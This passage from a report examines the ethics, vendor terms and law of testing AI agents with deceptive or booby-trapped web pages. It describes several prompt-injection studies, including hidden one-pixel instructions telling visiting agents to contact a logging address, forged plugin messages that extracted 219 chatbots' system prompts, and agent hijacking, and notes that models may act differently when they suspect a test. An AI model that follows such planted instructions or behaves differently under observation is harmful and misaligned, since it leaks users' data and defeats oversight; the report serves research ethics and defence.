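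| Harmless payloads | Padilla confirmed database flaws without reading or keeping the contents | Side effects that the tester did not foresee |
| Rate limits | Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions in three hours. Padilla opened no more than three connections at once to a cloud-hosted site | Harm that takes only one request |
| Ethics-board approval | Fayolle and colleagues had their university's approval. The board consulted by Chen and colleagues replied that the study needed no review | Harm to companies and website owners |
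| Withheld materials | Zendel and colleagues will release their full set of fake reviews only on request. Spira and colleagues removed details that attackers could copy | Attackers who work out the method themselves |

Readers probably overrate approval by an ethics board more than any other safeguard. These boards exist to protect human subjects. The board that Chen and colleagues consulted found that their study involved no human data or samples, which was a reasonable finding for pages of made-up prose. A board might find the same for a page that slanders a railway, because a railway is not a human subject either. Testers therefore still have to consider for themselves whether the page could harm the railway.

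Withholding materials also has a drawback, because other researchers cannot easily check an attack they have not seen. Chen and colleagues could release their test pages and code because these contained nothing dangerous. Zendel and colleagues held back the fake reviews but published the full text of the instruction that defends against them, so that vendors could use it right away.

For their checks on public websites, Chen and colleagues used only sites whose robots.txt file allowed both their own downloader and the vendors' fetchers. This kept them from sending a fetcher to a page whose owner had disallowed it, without relying on the fetcher to obey the file. Other testers could easily take the same precaution.

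### A trap for any passing agent

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test run in April 2026 on the website of the computer scientist Martin Monperrus. The server added one of three hidden instructions, chosen at random, to its pages in white text one pixel high. Each instruction asked visiting agents to contact a logging address and give their own name. The experiment ran for eleven days, until somebody reported the hidden text to the hosting provider as a policy violation. The write-up doesn't mention consent or an ethics review, and says the text caused no harm beyond a logged request.

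That assessment of the harm is plausible, because the instructions did not ask for anything about a user and an agent's name is hardly sensitive. But the instructions were on the ordinary pages of a working website. If someone sent an agent to read about Monperrus's research that week, it could have contacted the logging address without their knowledge.

The benefit was also small. The server logged 48 outside requests, and 10 or 11 of them (the write-up gives both figures) carried the marker showing which instruction they came from. None carried both the marker and a real name. Some of the marked requests came from GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and the write-up counts these as instructions carried out.

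A simpler explanation is that GPTBot collected the address from the page and visited it later, as crawlers do. It left the name blank or sent the page's unfilled placeholder, as we would expect from software that copies an address without following the sentence around it. The write-up gives this explanation for another crawler, Bytespider, whose requests included stray punctuation from the page. A control page with the same address and no instruction would have shown whether GPTBot was doing the same.

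The best defence of the experiment is that a tester cannot send GPTBot to a page and can only wait for it to visit, so an open trap may be the only way to study how a training crawler treats hidden text. This justifies showing the text to training crawlers, but not to agents that work for people. The server could have protected these agents with cloaking, by adding the hidden text only when a visitor identified itself as a training crawler. Some visitors identify themselves falsely, but the restriction would have spared most of these agents.

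The person who reported the page could not have known it was harmless, because an attacker's hidden text looks much the same. A note in the page's source with the study's name and a contact address would have let them ask before reporting it. But an agent might also read the note and behave differently, so the tester might prefer to put it on a separate page about the study.

### Hidden instructions from 219 websites

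Kaya and colleagues wanted their simulation to resemble real chatbots, but they did not know what instructions website owners give them. They randomly chose 300 websites that used the most popular plugin in their study, and exploited a flaw in the plugin to send each site's chatbot a forged message telling it to reveal its standing instructions. They obtained the instructions of 219 chatbots (73%) this way, compared with about 1% when they simply asked.

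The researchers ran this test on other people's live websites and set up no page of their own, so it is none of the three kinds this report distinguishes. It still raises the same question about strangers, because the owners of those 300 websites had not agreed to it.

The team took real precautions. Each request included the team's contact details, and its source network address led to a public page that explained the research and how to opt out. The researchers kept the collected instructions to themselves, changed nothing on the websites except the plugin's chat logs, and reported the flaw to the plugin's developer through its bug bounty programme, which rewards such reports.

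Some of the chatbots could use tools, such as one that looks up an order. The team avoided questioning the chatbots about these tools, because doing so might have triggered one. Instead, they read the list of tools from information that the plugin already exposed.

The opt-out probably protected few owners. To use it, an owner had to notice the contact details in the technical record of a request and act before the test ended. The plugins with this flaw did not show forged messages in the owner's dashboard. Many owners were also unlikely to be watching closely. In an earlier check of 200 websites that used such plugins, the team found 37 with a visible chatbot that did not work, 13 of them because the owner's OpenAI credit had run out. The bug bounty does not replace the owners' consent, because a plugin's developer can consent to tests of the plugin but not to the copying of instructions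 that its customers wrote.

About 76% of the instructions the team collected turned out to be slight variations on standard templates, with nothing sensitive in them. The team could learn this only by reading the instructions, so it could not use the finding to justify the test in advance. A business might have put a supplier's name or a discount limit in its instructions.

The stronger argument for testing live websites is that the team needed real examples to learn how owners write their instructions. It based the three versions in its simulation on those examples. The team could have proved that the flaw existed without touching a live website, by installing the plugin itself.

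The study tested more websites than it needed for its headline figure, a 73% success rate. With 100 websites and the same rate, the 95% range would have been about 64% to 81%, compared with 68% to 78% for 300. Either range shows that the flaw exposes most chatbots that use the plugin. The extra 200 websites helped mainly with the survey of how owners write instructions, and volunteers might have supplied some of those examples. The study is defensible on balance, but the team could probably have learned most of what it did while testing fewer websites whose owners had not volunteered.

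### Does it matter that the AI system is deceived?

Apart from the harms to people and organisations, someone might object to lying to the AI system itself. If the system has interests of its own, a lie could wrong it as it would wrong a person. Nobody knows whether current systems have such interests, but even if they do, giving one false opening hours for an afternoon would be a small wrong.

A more practical argument for honesty does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings. *Being Honest with AIs* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Lukas Finnveden, considers a future in which people want to make agreements with an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. They might, for example, offer it something in return for revealing its goals. The offer works only if the system believes it. But people control almost everything such a system sees, and they already test it constantly with invented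 situations, so it has good reason to assume that a genuine offer is another test. Finnveden proposes that AI companies commit to honesty in certain circumstances, such as whenever a message contains an agreed phrase, but he does not conclude that people should stop testing.

Deceptive tests could also make later tests less informative. If models learn from published studies that a strange page is often an experiment, they may behave better on strange pages than elsewhere. They might also take less care if they treat everything on the page as fake. Zenity exploited something similar when it told ChatGPT Atlas that the people it was messaging were fake.

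The reply is that agents have to withstand hostile pages whether or not researchers write any. Zendel and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found planted instructions on about 11,700 pages, most of them hidden in parts of the page that only a machine reads. That is about one page in 100,000, but an agent that reads the web for millions of people will encounter some of them. If nobody tests the agent with false pages first, the first hostile page it encounters may cost a user money. A few more false pages on a tester's own server hardly change what an agent should expect from the web.

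These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different speakers. A web page is text from a stranger, and no agent should treat it as a promise from the agent's vendor or user. A tester who puts false information on the page can still be honest in the chat. The lighthouse museum's tester, for example, wants to know what the chatbot will say about Sunday hours, and she can ask without inventing a story about herself.

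A page that poses as a message from the vendor to its own model is a harder case. A tester who writes a page in Anthropic's name offering Claude a deal gives later models a reason to doubt real offers from Anthropic. But attackers can write the same page, so a vendor needs to know whether its model would fall for it. The vendor is better placed than an outsider to run this test, and it can also reduce the problem by sending its real messages through a channel that no web page can imitate.

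## Do the vendors' terms of service allow it?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms mainly restrict what people do with an account, not what they publish on their own websites. A tester who invents opening hours for a museum and sends her own chatbot to read them breaks no obvious rule. If her page tells the chatbot to misbehave, the rules against bypassing safeguards apply. OpenAI promises legal protection for this kind of research under certain conditions, but Anthropic's promise probably doesn't cover most of it.

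### The tester as user and as website owner

A tester who uses her own account accepted the vendor's terms as a user when she opened it, but as a website owner she usually has no agreement with the vendor about what its fetcher will find on her site.

| Step | Role | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a test account | User | Accurate registration details, no sharing of the account |
| Write the page by hand and publish it | Website owner | The terms of the host and the domain registrar |
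| Ask a chatbot to write the page | User | The vendor's rules on content |
| Send the agent to the page | User | The vendor's rules on safeguards, and responsibility for what the agent does |
| Show the fetcher a different version | Website owner | Usually no contract with the vendor |
| Read the server log | Website owner | Usually no contract with the vendor |
| Collect the answers with a program | User | The vendor's rules on automation |

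Testers can easily break the rules on accounts by accident. They have good reason to fill an account with invented emails and contacts, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require true details at registration. Both also forbid users from making an account available to anyone else. Chen and colleagues' use of a volunteer's account is hard to reconcile with that rule. Having a colleague open and run her own account would avoid the problem.

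The two roles can also overlap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover ChatGPT Sites, a feature for building and publishing websites, so a tester who hosts her page there also has a contract with OpenAI about the page. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude for phishing sites that mimic real ones, for fake reviews, or for seeding the sources of AI answers with content that misrepresents its origin. A tester who asks Claude to draft her fake railway page is using Claude to make it, which she avoids by writing the page by hand.

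Anthropic's consumer terms make whoever provides third-party content responsible for it. If a tester plants an instruction on her own page and then uses her own account to send Claude to read it, she is both the third party and the user. Anthropic could reasonably treat the two steps as one act.

Someone who sets an open trap may have no account with the vendors, in which case their terms restrict her least, even though her test exposes strangers to the most risk. The companies' rules for researchers probably don't protect her either, because both sets of rules require researchers to leave other people's accounts alone.

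### The main clauses compared

OpenAI's terms for individuals cover ChatGPT. Businesses and API users have a separate agreement, and individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have another. Anthropic has one contract for Claude's apps and another for its API, but its Usage Policy applies to both. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates the policy's current version to 12 November 2026. For outside researchers, OpenAI publishes bug bounty rules and Anthropic has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025).

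| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned (terms, January 2026) | Banned without prior authorisation, with prompt injection as an example (Usage Policy, November 2026) |
| Automated access | No extracting of data or answers by program (terms, January 2026) | No bots or scripts, except through the API or with explicit permission (consumer terms, October 2025) |
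| Reverse engineering | No attempts to discover the underlying models, algorithms or systems (terms, January 2026) | No reducing of the service to human-readable form (consumer terms, October 2025) |
| Authorised testing | Tests that follow the bounty rules (November 2025) | Tests for technical flaws that follow the disclosure policy (February 2025) |
| Safe harbour | Yes (bounty rules, November 2025) | Yes, if Anthropic decides that the research was in good faith (February 2025) |
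| Does it cover misled models? | Yes, if the tester follows the rules | Probably not, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models |

Google, Perplexity and xAI have contracts of their own, and permission from OpenAI or Anthropic does not carry over to them.

The ban on bypassing safeguards matters most to a tester. Anthropic's version covers instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, for instance by prompt injection. A page that lists false Sunday hours doesn't fall under it, since the page contains no instructions and the resulting answer harms nobody. The ban clearly covers a line telling Claude to copy the user's login details. A line telling Claude to mention teapots is a prompt injection with a harmless result, so a tester could argue that the ban doesn't cover it. Anthropic could answer that the tester was still trying to get past a guardrail.

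Zendel and colleagues' fake safety warnings are harder to classify, because they misled the models without giving any instruction.

Anthropic's policy has an exception for security research, but it is in the section on breaking into computer systems. It allows people to test systems that they own or that the owner has authorised them to test. The lighthouse museum's tester owns her web server, so she may use Claude to look for weaknesses in it. But she does not own Claude, and a different section bans bypassing guardrails without Anthropic's prior authorisation.

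The rules on automation steer testers towards the API, whose results may not hold for the chatbot websites. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues used a program to send questions to the websites. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid this without the company's permission. A tester who wants to stay within the terms can type each question herself, as Chen and colleagues did for the apps. At two minutes each, the 180 questions needed to compare two positions across three vendors would take her six hours. That is tedious but feasible, though a study with thousands of questions would take too long.

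OpenAI's clause on reverse engineering is broader than Anthropic's. Measuring how long OpenAI keeps a copy of a page could count as trying to discover how its "systems" work. The tester's best defence is that she only watched her own server and read answers that OpenAI chose to give her. This is a good argument, but nothing in the clause guarantees that OpenAI would accept it.

OpenAI's service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, hold users responsible for their agents' actions and purchases and require them to supervise each task according to its possible consequences. Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for all actions, and require them to cover Anthropic's losses from a breach of the terms. OpenAI's terms for individuals impose a similar duty to pay only on businesses and organisations. If a misled agent leaves the test page and orders something from a real shop, the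 tester can't make the chatbot's vendor pay by arguing that its model made the mistake.

### OpenAI's protection and the 50% rule

OpenAI's bounty rules authorise testing that complies with them and take precedence over its other agreements where the two conflict. Under these rules, OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or for most other problems with what a model says. But it separately promises safe harbour for research on these "model issues", so a tester can be protected even when she receives no reward.

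To qualify for the protection, she must use only her own accounts, avoid harming other users' experience, and report what she finds without demanding anything in return. She must also keep the details confidential until OpenAI agrees to their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. A test on her own accounts fits these conditions well, but OpenAI's permission would not cover the use of a railway's name on a lookalike page.

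In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some reports of misled agents. It covers text from an outsider that reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Zenity's WhatsApp attack on Atlas fits this description. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, any victim account must be the researcher's own test account. The flaw must also be one that OpenAI could fix through clear steps.

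A chatbot that only repeats a false fact fits the programme less well. SPLX's page about the invented designer produced a damaging description, but the agent took no action and leaked nothing. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite remedy.

The attack must also work at least half the time. A tester sees only a sample of attempts, so she needs a success rate well above half to be confident that it does. In 30 trials, she needs at least 21 successes before the 95% range for the attack's true rate lies wholly above half. OpenAI's staff face the same uncertainty when they check her report. If an attack works exactly half the time and they try it ten times, they have about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. The announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts, so a tester should send her full counts and not just her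 best recording.

A threshold makes sense for a company that must reproduce a fault to fix it, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in five would miss the threshold, yet it could still empty many accounts if enough agents read the page.

### Anthropic's narrower promise

Anthropic's disclosure policy covers technical flaws in its systems. It expressly excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers. Anthropic welcomes reports of safety problems and jailbreaks at a separate address, but this invitation is not a promise not to sue over the research behind them. The policy's safe harbour applies to research that follows the policy, and Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

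Anthropic's bug bounty policy on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes, makes a similar distinction. Under the version of 7 May 2026, Anthropic pays for reports of flaws in infrastructure and code, but not for reports of jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations.

A test that misleads an agent can involve both model behaviour and a software flaw. In the fake coffee shop test, Claude believed a bogus identity check, which is a matter of model behaviour, but the links that let it send out personal details look like an ordinary software flaw. A researcher who reported the links could fairly claim to be within the policy, though one who showed only that Claude believed the check probably could not.

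The bounty rules also require researchers to put their HackerOne name in a header on their requests and to register test accounts with a HackerOne email address. This helps Anthropic distinguish them from attackers, but it also shows Anthropic which accounts belong to testers. Researchers studying how Claude treats ordinary users would therefore have to trust that Anthropic was not treating their accounts differently.

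Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a technique that works across a wide range of questions) that extracts detailed information about biological threats. It does not cover tests that mislead agents with web pages. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

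The safest course for a test with planted instructions is therefore to ask Anthropic first. Its disclosure policy gives an address for questions about whether research is consistent with the policy, and a tester can ask without naming the domain or the date of the test.

### What seven developers offered in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *legal safe harbour*, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, from a *technical safe harbour*, a promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. A vendor can keep the first promise and still end a study by closing the account. The paper's review, done in March 2024, covered the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere.

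They found that existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and they found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney, most often by Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, but they describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds could soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email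 addresses made it hard to open a new account.

This evidence shows that suspensions happened but not how common they were. It came from the authors' own circle, and they acknowledge that it omits people who were deterred from doing such research. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The artist's case concerned copyright, so it is only indirect evidence of how a vendor would treat someone who tests an agent with a false web page.

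One objection to a technical safe harbour is that any attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer check suspensions afterwards. Either way, protection would depend on what the researcher had done. A tester could easily show this with a written plan, a domain in her own name and a complete server log.

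OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, and its Safety Bug Bounty now mentions hijacked agents. Anthropic's consumer terms now point users to an appeals process for suspensions. But Anthropic alone still decides what counts as good faith, and its safe harbour is a promise only about legal action. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend an account that could cause risk or harm, even if the user has broken no rule.

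Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The figure covers all users and does not show how many, if any, were researchers. With that many bans, a tester probably should not count on a person considering her motives before her account is closed.

A suspension mid-study can do more damage than the loss of the subscription. If a vendor closes the account after 90 of 180 trials, the tester loses the chat history and cannot finish her comparison under the same conditions. Opening a replacement account would make things worse, since Anthropic forbids using one to get around a ban. She should save every answer outside the account as she goes, and alternate the conditions so that the first half of the study is usable on its own.

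### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt and that would remove much of this uncertainty (HackerOne, 2026). The statement defines good-faith AI research as testing a system for flaws or unintended outcomes, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Deceiving an agent with an invented page on a private address easily fits this definition.

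An organisation that adopts the statement promises to treat such research as authorised and not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypassed technical protections. It also gives the research a limited exemption from any clause in its terms that would hinder it. If someone else takes legal action against her, the organisation will help make it known that she acted in good faith.

HackerOne also advises organisations not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. Under Anthropic's May 2026 policy, Anthropic alone decides whether research was in good faith, although it runs its programme on HackerOne's platform.

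The launch announcement names no adopter. It mentions Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer, which doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the new statement. New HackerOne programmes include the older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but each organisation has to opt in to the AI version. Those that opt in display a badge on their programme page. OpenAI runs its bounties on another platform, Bugcrowd, and says its rules are based on disclose.io's model policies. The standard *Safe Harbor* clause in those policies also exempts research from conflicting terms of service.

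Adopting the statement does not change which systems a programme covers, so a researcher still has to read the scope. The statement also does not guarantee that her account will stay open. Automated monitoring could still flag her planted instruction and suspend her, although the exemption from the terms would give her a good argument on appeal.

The other limit is that an organisation can authorise tests only of AI systems it owns or controls. HackerOne makes clear that such authorisation does not bind third parties. Zenity's second test began with OpenAI's browser and ended with Amazon's shopping assistant, so OpenAI's permission could have covered only part of it. Chatbots on small shops' websites are even more complicated, because one company supplies the model, another supplies the plugin, and the shop writes the instructions.

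### Hosts, registrars and forums

A vendor's promise does not bind the companies that keep the test page online. A complaint to the hosting provider ended the hidden-text experiment on Martin Monperrus's website. A provider that receives such a complaint sees a page with concealed instructions for AI agents and has little reason to investigate whether they are part of a study.

Lookalike pages carry the greatest risk because they resemble phishing. Before registering a domain that imitates a railway's, a tester should check the registrar's and the host's rules on impersonation, tell both about the study, and ask whether they will allow it. She loses nothing if they refuse at that stage, but a takedown halfway through the trials could leave the vendors' systems with a stored error for every address she has used. She could also run the server on her own hardware, so that she would not depend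 on a hosting company, though she would still depend on the registrar.

Forums are different because the tester is also a user of the forum. When Li and colleagues planted their posts on Reddit, no AI vendor could have excused them from Reddit's rules. Vendors' own rules can also require testers to follow a forum's terms. Anthropic forbids people to use Claude to circumvent the terms of other platforms. For tests of MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires researchers to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. A tester can avoid most of this by building a small forum on her own server, as Shapira and colleagues did with their travel site and its comment section, but then she can't learn whether agents trust Reddit more than an unknown site.

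## Which laws apply to such a test?

Researchers who test a chatbot through their own account with invented data probably break no computer-crime law in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Setting up a publicly accessible server that tricks strangers' AI agents into revealing private information could be a crime in all three, and a page that imitates a real site also raises issues under trademark and domain-name law. Much of this is argued by analogy, because the leading cases involve a police database, scraped profiles and a shopping agent, not researchers who misled a chatbot.

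### Who has accessed whose computer?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers almost any computer connected to the internet. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. A company can also sue under the Act if a violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

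In an own-account test, the vendor's fetcher contacts the tester's server at her invitation, whereas a hacking case usually involves the accused connecting to someone else's computer. If she has accessed anything without permission, it must be the vendor's computers, which she reaches through her account.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the database was open to him whatever his reason for using it. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A tester with an account is allowed to use the chat window, and asking the chatbot to read a misleading page does not take her into any part of the system that is closed to her. She would exceed her access if her planted instruction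 brought back another customer's chats.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether a contract alone can limit authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so a vendor could still argue that someone who breaks its rule against bypassing safeguards has exceeded that access. Lower courts have been reluctant to agree. The case closest to a deceptive test is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by posting fictitious profiles, although the sites' terms banned false information. A federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking such terms was not a crime under the CFAA.

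Ignoring a direct order to stay away is more serious. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept using Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that this access was unauthorised even though Facebook's users had voluntarily shared their logins with the company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. If a vendor closes a tester's account and tells her in writing not to return, opening another account could breach the CFAA as well as the contract.

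In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), however, the same court doubted that visiting a page open to everyone could be "without authorization" at all. hiQ had copied profiles that anyone could read without logging in, and LinkedIn had told it to stop. If a tester bars fetchers in robots.txt but leaves her page open to browsers, and a vendor's fetcher reads it anyway, she has shown that the vendor ignored a convention, but probably not that it committed a computer crime. hiQ still lost in the end because the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

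### Whose permission counts when an agent enters another site?

An agent that leaves the test page may enter a website whose owner does not want it there. In the leading case on this, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose assistant can shop in a customer's logged-in account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and Comet's assistant did not identify itself to the store. In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction. Courthouse News quoted her as writing that Comet had the user's permission but not Amazon's.

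The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded from how the Comet browser works that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests Amazon's pages from there. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person or a company, and it considered the assistant only a tool.

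Perplexity had compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant works autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for what it does. The court acknowledged that no earlier case was a good fit. It was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. It relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

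The court decided who had accessed Amazon. It did not decide whether Amazon had to allow that access, so the ruling does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give AI developers some protection. The decision is less reassuring for testers, because the tester is the user. If her agent leaves the lighthouse museum's site for a real shop's, she is probably the one who has accessed the shop's site, and she can't easily shift the blame to the vendor. She therefore has a legal reason, as well as the ethical one, to block every address except those of her test sites.

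The ruling may not extend to ordinary chatbots. Fetchers such as ChatGPT-User send their requests from the vendor's servers, so a court could find that the vendor rather than the user accesses the site. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a company could control an assistant closely enough to access a site through it.

That open question is the most important one for open traps. Suppose a hidden instruction takes over a stranger's agent and makes it search the stranger's mailbox. The user did not ask for this, and whoever wrote the page is now directing the tool. A prosecutor could argue that the trap's author used the agent to enter the mailbox. California's computer-crime law may be easier to apply, because it also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes someone else's computer to be accessed.

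*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling in its lawsuit against Perplexity. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and showed users a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) points out that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

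On 1 December a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but let the company pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant on those devices reaches Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the reasoning that protected Comet in August would not apply to it.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge had indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might also be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). This could matter to researchers because, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an employee or outside tester who runs an agent on Amazon to see how it performs is a user like any other.

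### Can a web page count as an attack?

Another part of the CFAA punishes a person who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, even if that person never accessed the computer. A web page is information, and a hidden instruction to an agent is arguably a command, even in plain English. The fetcher's request for the page probably does not help the tester, since people also request the infected files they download.

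The answer therefore depends on whether the test causes damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. False Sunday hours leave the fetcher and the model working as before. A vendor could argue that a false page in its store impairs the integrity of its information, but the stored copy matches what the server sent, and the tester did not intend to corrupt anything. The endless redirect that xAI's fetcher followed up to 77 times put almost no load on xAI's systems. A page designed to exhaust a fetcher's memory would be much harder to defend.

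The legality of planting instructions depends largely on whose data is at risk. A tester who tells her own agent to delete an invented file on her own computer has authorised the damage. The same instruction in an open trap would delete a stranger's file, and its wording would prove her intent. An instruction to reveal a user's name damages nothing, so this part of the Act would not cover it, though privacy law might.

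A vendor that sues must also show $5,000 in losses. This may not be hard, because Chesney counted the hours that Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. At $100 an hour, fifty hours of investigation would be enough. In *Van Buren*, however, the Supreme Court described loss more narrowly, focusing on technological harm such as corrupted files, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide the question in Amazon's case. A tester can keep the vendor's costs down by giving a contact address, so that an engineer who notices odd requests can ask about them instead of spending a week tracing them.

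### What prosecutors have promised

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice (2022) told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, where the results serve mainly to promote security or safety. A researcher who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the specialists' advice, according to Legal News (2022).

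The department will also decline to prosecute most cases in which someone merely exceeded what a contract allowed, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). That removes most of the criminal risk of breaching a chatbot's terms.

The policy fits some tests of AI systems better than others. An agent that can be hijacked into leaking a user's address has a security flaw in the usual sense, but a chatbot that repeats a false closing time may not. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." This gap matters less when a test produces only a wrong answer in the tester's own chat, because prosecutors would have little to charge.

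A more important limit is that the policy binds only federal prosecutors. It does not affect civil liability under the CFAA, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* stresses, so a vendor, a railway or the owner of a hijacked agent could still sue. State prosecutors can apply their own laws, and the department can withdraw the policy. A vendor's safe harbour fills part of this gap, because the company most likely to sue promises not to.

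### Getting past technical locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The typical case is breaking the encryption on a film. Putting a false page on the tester's own server does not circumvent any such measure. Researchers worried, however, that tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules might count as circumventing an access control on the vendor's software.

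Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, the Librarian refused researchers' request for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, including work on biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, had concluded that the problems researchers described came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. For example, an exemption would not have stopped a vendor from closing a researcher's account. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also attributes the refusal to insufficient evidence that section 1201 was deterring researchers.

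The Copyright Office refused the exemption but took the view that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains. On that view, most testers do not need an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". But this is an agency's opinion, and a judge in a later lawsuit could disagree. NTIA, the government's adviser on telecommunications policy, had supported enabling the research.

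The current exemptions, including an older one for conventional security research, took effect on 28 October 2024 and last three years, so the next decision is due by October 2027. In the last round, the Copyright Office published its proposals a year before the decision. On the same schedule, the next proposals would appear in autumn 2026. A second AI petition would need better evidence than the first, such as a researcher who dropped a study because a vendor threatened her under section 1201, rather than one who lost her account.

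Reddit's lawsuit over its marked post relies on the same ban and is still undecided. Reddit alleges that SerpApi and other data sellers bypassed the barriers that Google uses to keep scrapers away from its search results. The risk for testers lies in how they collect answers, since Reddit's use of a marked post is not in question. Someone who bypasses Google's barriers to record thousands of AI Overviews automatically could face a similar claim from Google.

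### Borrowed names, logos and addresses

US trademark law mainly prohibits using another company's mark to sell or advertise something in a way likely to confuse buyers. The imitation railway page sells nothing, and no traveller should see it if the tester keeps it out of search engines, so her position is fairly strong. It is weaker if she works for a firm that sells protection against fake websites, because the railway could argue that the test is advertising.

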